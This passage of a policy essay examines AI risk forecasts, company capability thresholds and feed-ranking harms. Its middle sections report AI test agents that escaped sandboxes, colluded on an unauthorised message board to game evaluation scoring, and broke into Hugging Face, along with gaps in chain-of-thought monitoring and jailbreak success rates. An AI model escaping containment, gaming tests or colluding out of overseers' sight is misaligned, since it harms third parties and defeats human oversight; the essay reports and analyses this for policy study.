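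G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. F's average advantage on this score is about ε/4 on the rare events, which are a fraction ε of all events, so it is about ε²/4 overall, or 0.000025. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and F's overall advantage on it is about ε³/3, or 0.0000003. Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*), which must fall well below F's advantage before anyone can tell F and G apart. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

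These numbers depend on the design of the test. F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores independently. If they answered the same questions, their scores would match on 99% of them, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score. A test containing only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. So people can detect overestimates of rare events if they have enough comparable events to test. Nobody has 300 events comparable to an AI catastrophe, so this objection stems largely from the lack of precedents.

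Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting errors tend to overstate the risk. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about extinction. They also blame the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. The selection effects are plausible. The scoring rule distorts forecasts less than they suggest, because the average is also the right number for weighing expected costs against expected benefits.

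By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%.

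Overall, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. They sometimes overestimated technological progress as well as underestimating it. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

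Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, which is the most relevant result for policy. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody can yet use the short-term record to choose between 0.38% and 3%. It also weakens their 2024 claim that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress itself. This doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is too low, because a person can underestimate how well an AI system will do at mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control.

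### What the numbers are still good for

People who defend forecasts of AI catastrophe say everyone makes them anyway. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants in congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, though hardly anyone says how large. Stating a number lets others challenge that assumption. "Very unlikely" can mean one in ten to one official and one in a million to another, and they may not notice that they disagree.

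Putting numbers on forecasts can also show what evidence would change someone's mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 2%. Her colleague thinks the same event is 80% likely, so it would raise his estimate only to 10.2%. If it didn't happen, his estimate would fall to 9.2%. They have learnt that the event would surprise her and sharply raise her estimate but barely change his, which they could not have learnt from arguing about whether the danger is "serious".

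None of this requires the 10% to be accurate, and that limits what it can justify. Forecasts of war can be more useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Governments could usefully watch that estimate because wars have many precedents and the answer came within weeks. A forecast of extinction by 2100 has no such precedents and no quick answer.

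Another objection is that the unreliability of the estimates also undermines the essay's own conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can say how large the risk is. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that any choice of priorities implies a judgement about likelihood, even if the person choosing claims to be uncertain.

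They answer a related point by arguing that the burden of proof is unequal, because people who want to limit freedom must justify the estimates they rely on. That is a good reason not to impose a restriction yet. But a rule about who has to prove what doesn't support the factual claim that restrictions would make AI more dangerous, which needs its own evidence.

A third reader raised a problem that affects both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, but a single figure for the chance of catastrophe combines the danger with people's expected response to it. The two are easy to separate for an asteroid, whose approach doesn't depend on what people do, but not for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells. A forecaster might therefore say 0.5% because she thinks the danger is small, or because she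 thinks it is large and expects governments to act. In the second case, if officials took the low figure as a reason not to act, the forecast would no longer hold.

### Whether more evidence will end the disagreement

If the two camps disagreed mainly about the next few years, a government could wait and see who was right. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they did, in a study later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, all of them domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They looked for "cruxes", questions mostly due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their views most.

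The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the change in their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, so neither misunderstanding nor lack of effort seems to explain the gap.

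One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated how much the answer to such a question should narrow the gap between the two sides on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. One of the top cruxes would narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points, or about 5%. At that rate, most of the disagreement will remain after 2030.

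The participants agreed about some large matters. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40% that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

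The study had only 22 participants, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, referred some of the worried ones. It also measured how people in 2023 expected to respond to new evidence, and they may respond more strongly when they see it. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a demonstration of some kind, though it did not clearly meet the terms of the question about replication and shutdown.

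### Choosing without a trusted probability

Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice is to adopt measures that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this rule does. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. A programme to secure the computers of hospitals and power grids costs 10 units, prevents 12 units of ordinary crime and removes 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A strict licensing system for AI models costs 100 units, has no other benefit and removes 30% of the risk. The table gives the net benefit of each at zero risk, at the two medians from the tournament and at the worried group's final estimate:

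| Chance of catastrophe | Security programme | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −100 |
| 0.38% | 2.4 | −89 |
| 3% | 5 | −10 |
| 20% | 22 | 500 |

The security programme passes at every estimate, so people who disagree about AI can all support it. Licensing fails the rule, but if the true figure is 20%, a government that stopped at the security programme would give up a benefit of 500 units. A measure that does some good at every estimate may do far too little at the highest one. The first reader made this point in commenting that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

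Licensing breaks even here at a risk of about 3.3%, which lies between the estimates of the tournament's AI experts and those of the worried group. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, licensing is a net loss at every estimate, and the loss grows with the risk. Whether licensing raises or lowers the risk then matters more than the probability of catastrophe, and both they and their opponents could gather evidence on that question.

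Forecasters can also express ignorance without reducing it to one probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has some of its faces hidden. You know that one face has a star and that three more might. The share of faces you know have a star, called "belief", is 1/6, and the share that could have one, called "plausibility", is 4/6. A single number such as 2/6 wouldn't show that most of the uncertainty comes from not having looked. Looking at a hidden face narrows the gap between the two measures, but rolling the die again doesn't.

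That fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal in its own right. Its overall approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover. They don't give probabilities and say they are describing what they see as the median outcome. A median forecast is a reasonable way to predict jobs or growth but a poor way to judge the risk of catastrophe. Even most people who worry about catastrophe think it less likely than not, so a forecast could be right about the median outcome and the danger would be just as large.

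Toby Ord (2026) applies similar humility to dates in *Broad Timelines*, arguing that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one year. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses "transformative" to mean, roughly, powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting advanced AI soon, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

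*Broad Timelines* warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they prefer, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because the experts also consider no eruption credible. It also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since that probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but blunt measures. The paper argues that governments should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. It gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

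One commenter disagrees about where people should put their effort. They think there is a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. They also think that work designed for an early arrival will still be useful if AI comes late, but that work designed for a late arrival often won't help if AI comes early. If they are right, Cotton-Barratt's case for hedging against early arrival is stronger.

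Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to accept forecasts of milestones like these than forecasts of extinction, provided the milestone is clear. But in 2024 they complained that clear milestones often mean little. At the time, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed with that forecast because the question only required good results in graduate examinations. Ord prefers a vaguer definition because a precise one, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would leave planners to guess how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. His definition can be enough for general planning, but a policy that takes effect automatically needs a precise one.

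### Resilience or restriction

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but challenged them on safety. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concludes that AI is not a normal technology, because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. He supports "extraordinary" rules that could stop companies from selling dangerous products.

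Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of expected harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They don't rule out extraordinary measures but want stronger justification for them. The paper puts less weight than the 2024 essay on whether forecasts are reliable and more on whether restrictions work.

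They mainly argue that restrictions would only briefly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they say that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to control both downloadable models and paid access to others, and keep extending those controls. If one technical advance made models much cheaper to train, the controls could all fail at once and leave society unprepared.

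Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the effort on defence instead. When the internet brought computer worms, people responded mostly with better software, automated testing and payments to anyone who reported a flaw, and did not restrict access to computers. For years, defenders have used freely available tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor still say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that attackers might gain the advantage for a time, as they did in the early days of the internet.

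The argument is strongest when applied to misuse, where the attacker is not the company that built the model. It applies less well when a company's own system causes the damage. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents belonged to OpenAI, so a rule about how OpenAI contains its agents would burden the company responsible. The gap of a few months also matters less, because the rule would aim to prevent an accident at one developer, which can still be useful when similar models exist elsewhere.

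Resilience also needs governments to do things they have mostly failed to do, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. A president can order a restriction alone, but resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. In May 2026 they wrote that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, where people on both sides agree. Their programme therefore also depends on a prediction, that governments will become better at ordinary policymaking in time.

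Kapoor and Narayanan have also adjusted their account of the technology. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim, noting that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

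### What counts as enough evidence

The same dispute has already affected legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. As *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recounts, the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science.

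Waiting to observe a harm before regulating can't work if the harm would be irreversible, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the opening lines of their 2024 essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. The evidence available also depends partly on policy. If companies don't have to report incidents or let outsiders test their models, lawmakers will see little sign of danger whether or not it exists, and can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to require reports. The case for "process" rules, such as a duty to report incidents, therefore survives most of the objections to forecasting. Such a duty burdens companies far less than a ban, and it is useful whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%.

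LawAI, a legal research group, extends this to argue for "optionality", or building government capacity that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios. LawAI assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but its argument doesn't depend on knowing what dangers that AI will bring. A sceptic can accept most of this and still worry that an agency built to keep options open will look for reasons to use its powers.

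Process rules don't settle what a government should do when the reports show danger. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, so a legislature could decide in advance which test results would trigger which safeguards. Opponents who will never agree on the probability of catastrophe might agree on such a rule, since the sceptics would expect the safeguards never to be triggered. The legislature would still have to specify tests for abilities that no system yet has. AI companies have already tried to do this for themselves by setting capability thresholds.

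## Company safety thresholds written before the systems existed

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both policies prescribed responses to abilities that no system yet had. If the strong form of the information argument were right, these rules should have been useless once the abilities arrived. Some of the abilities have now arrived, since OpenAI has rated two of its models above its highest threshold for computer hacking.

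### From a named ability to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the promise behind these policies an "if-then commitment". A developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests new models for the ability and delays any model that has it before the safeguards are ready.

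People can support such a promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will come, as Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones.

Testers don't need to know how an AI system works inside to check whether it can break into a well-defended computer. Companies writing thresholds still have to guess which abilities will be dangerous, and someone has to devise a test and a safeguard in time.

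Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It expected these to come either from people misusing a model or from a model acting on its own against its designers' intent. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). By late 2024, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, existing models had to meet the ASL-2 standard, and a model that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or do AI research by itself would have to meet ASL-3.

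Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, staff would rate each new model from "low" to "critical" in four categories. Dawn (2023) lists these as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, including whether a model could escape its programmers' control. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. The company also promised to look for "unknown-unknowns", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, TheZvi was glad that the framework existed but found it vague. He thought its critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it would work only if people followed its spirit and did not game the metrics.

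OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. A model rated High now needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

### Three thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's models approached the High threshold first in biology, and in June 2025 the company described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. In July it began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online for users, as High in biology. In February 2026 it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI made both decisions as precautions, without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous.

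The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is much higher. A model reaches it if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

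On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Separately, experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system. By 1 September, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

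OpenAI named the danger in 2023, wrote the rule about safeguards during development in 2025, and finished the test in the summer of 2026. The first two steps were possible before the system existed. This refutes the strong form of the information argument as a general claim about abilities nobody has seen yet.

It is less clear how much the framework changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company had learnt in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to be careful with Astra under any policy. The decisions on biology and on GPT-5.3-Codex are better evidence of the framework's effect, since no such accident preceded them.

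A defender of the strong form could also say that hacking was an easy case. People have broken into computers for decades, so describing a machine that does it expertly takes little foresight. It is harder to write a threshold for an ability that no person has. The case therefore supports preparing for the next few steps in AI more than preparing for superintelligence.

The framework also did not define how safe is safe enough. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model, although OpenAI has other filters behind it. OpenAI, which stood to profit from the release, judged that the risk was low enough.

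In November OpenAI went further and gave some vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it had built to find and exploit security flaws and had also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release anything rated above "medium". That rating took safeguards into account, while the new one describes the model's ability, so the two rules are not directly comparable. But outsiders now have no published rating of the risk that remains after safeguards.

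### The Hugging Face attack happened before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but they found a way out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

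OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the reason they gave most often in their chains of thought was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick it.

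The tests contributed to this behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. This is reward hacking of the kind Alexander had predicted in general terms, and in this case it involved another company's servers.

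OpenAI's thresholds did not clearly cover this. The safeguards for a High model applied before deployment, and nobody was deploying a model. Those for a Critical model also applied during development, but OpenAI did not suspect that any model was Critical until August, almost four weeks after the break-in. The 2025 framework discussed models misbehaving inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written at the time, praised the company for covering this risk but found the proposed safeguards inadequate and too vague to be much of a commitment. OpenAI had also listed "bypassing safety mechanisms" among its research categories, which were for risks it did not yet understand or could not yet measure well.

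The frameworks also had a flaw that people could notice in 2023 without knowing anything about the models of 2026. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers must let it use that ability, so the test itself can cause harm. But OpenAI's strictest safeguards depended on the test's result, so they came after the test.

### What OpenAI didn't know and what it overlooked

OpenAI did lack some knowledge. It had checked the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. It had also trained models to collaborate on some tasks, and it believes this led them to collaborate where they were not supposed to.

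Other failures had little to do with predicting the future. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant the message board was. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

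OpenAI also had software that monitored models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. That gives a company in a hurry a reason to leave some work unmonitored, although OpenAI does not say cost was the reason here.

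OpenAI later replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learnt from the attack, which weakens this evidence. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, which their agreement with OpenAI excluded. An incident on 20 September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

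After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI attributed the August slowdown partly to Astra's abilities, so the threshold may have contributed to it. The September stop followed an accident, whereas if-then commitments are supposed to make a company slow down before anything goes wrong.

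### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a stronger promise than OpenAI's. The company committed to stop building larger models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It repeated a version of the commitment in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

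In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews, and has an appendix on competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an imagined scenario posted on LessWrong, quotes the appendix and applies it to a case where Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. On that reading, Anthropic must delay development until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer has a lead.

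Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its competitors and needs five months to make a dangerous model safe. Under the 2023 promise it would wait five months, but under the appendix, read this way, it could proceed after two. If it were in second place, it would have no lead to use up before proceeding.

Ignorance explains part of the change. Anthropic had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels for later, so it had promised to meet standards it had not yet written. But a rival's progress does not show whether Anthropic's own model is dangerous, so a condition based on the size of Anthropic's lead is a response to competition.

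That response is defensible, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI reserved a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

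*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by TheZvi, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint, among others, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Calvin also objected that a separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance had no binding rules on using models inside the company, the gap that mattered at OpenAI in July. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict filtering of biological questions. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes accepts losses for safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so next, as the promise was meant to let them do.

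*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should behave as if they had written their thresholds years ago. In 2020, someone might have proposed pausing development if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. But that person could have misjudged what such behaviour would mean, since a model can deceive researchers in an experiment without being able to do much damage. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommended publishing policies early and revising them, which allows for such mistakes.

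A company can weaken a safety threshold because it has learnt something or because keeping the threshold has become expensive. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which when the company that would lose money by pausing also decides whether to revise the threshold. It helps to ask whether the company can name a finding about its models that would have justified the change even if it had no competitors.

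Anthropic's new safety goals are at least easier to check. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. In October, it reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal, after comparing the method with outside attempts made between April and September. But Anthropic judged its own result, and meeting such a goal on time does not by itself hold back a model that needs better safeguards.

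### Thresholds since October 2026

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the decision reflects where the research is heading.

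This threshold is harder to test than one for hacking. Testers can try a model on a set of software flaws before release, but they can measure a company's rate of progress only over months. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic includes values above and below a doubling. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company has admitted it did not always notice faster progress promptly and might miss it again. Anthropic acted on a forecast rather than wait for a measurement that could come too late.

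In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no accident had prompted the delay. These delays are closer to what the 2023 policy promised than anything OpenAI did after July, but Anthropic chose the length of both.

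In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks for laws that would limit the speed of AI development for every company. If Amodei thinks a 60-day wait is right but will accept only 14 days while rivals are free not to wait at all, the difference roughly measures how much competition reduces caution. It might also reflect practical difficulties with a new rule, since he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi doubts the whole strategy, because a company that races to build superintelligence encourages others to race, even while setting a good example.

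OpenAI has tried to close the gap exposed in July. It now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning and testing, and it trains frontier models on systems that are kept off the live internet. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision concerned the model's behaviour rather than the capabilities that the thresholds had covered.

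Outside groups also have more access to AI companies than before. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These groups may be able to report when a company overlooks a warning or weakens a rule because it is expensive to follow, which a written threshold cannot reveal.

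These changes give some support to the weak form of the information argument. Within a few months of one accident, OpenAI wrote rules for internal testing that more than two years of planning had not produced. But the accident was not the only way to learn that such rules were needed. The critique of OpenAI's framework had called the safeguards against misbehaving models inadequate 15 months before the attack, and OpenAI's own staff had seen the message board in May.

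## Harms from ranking systems now in use

Critics who put present harms first must show that feeds cause serious harm and that people understand the harm well enough to reduce it. Researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement shows people more angry posts, and some evidence that it can change political opinions. They know much less about whether feeds damage teenagers' mental health, which is the most serious alleged harm. The software that distributes job and housing adverts gets less attention, although the evidence against it is stronger.

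### How X fills a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is one of the easier large platforms to study from outside because it has published much of its ranking code, starting in March 2023. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* notes that a release in January 2026 left out the weights for the predicted actions. X published them in August 2026. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the systems that use its Grok models to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

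The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a request through the August code. Its author read the code with the help of AI, so the details warrant some caution. But Social Media Today reports the same weights for replies and copied links, based on a Business Insider journalist's reading of the code.

When someone opens the feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. A retrieval model finds others by comparing a numerical summary of the person's past behaviour with a similar summary of each post.

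A ranking model then makes about 60 predictions for each candidate post, including the chance that the person will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The post's score is the weighted sum of these predictions.

Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow then keep 75% of their score. An author's second post keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, so that one author can't fill the feed. The software can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out posts that are too similar. Later checks remove some posts, so X keeps the top 50 posts in order to show 35.

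A person's response to a post becomes data for choosing what she sees next. If she replies to an insulting post to object to it, X records a reply, and her recent activity influences which posts the retrieval model finds for her. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, writes that the data used to train a ranking model matters much more than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

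### How a less-liked post can rank higher

Suppose a user might see either a photograph of a friend's garden or a political insult. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are real. The model predicts a 20% chance that she will like the photograph and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For the insult, it predicts a 6% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5:

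- Photograph: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15
- Insult: 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.28

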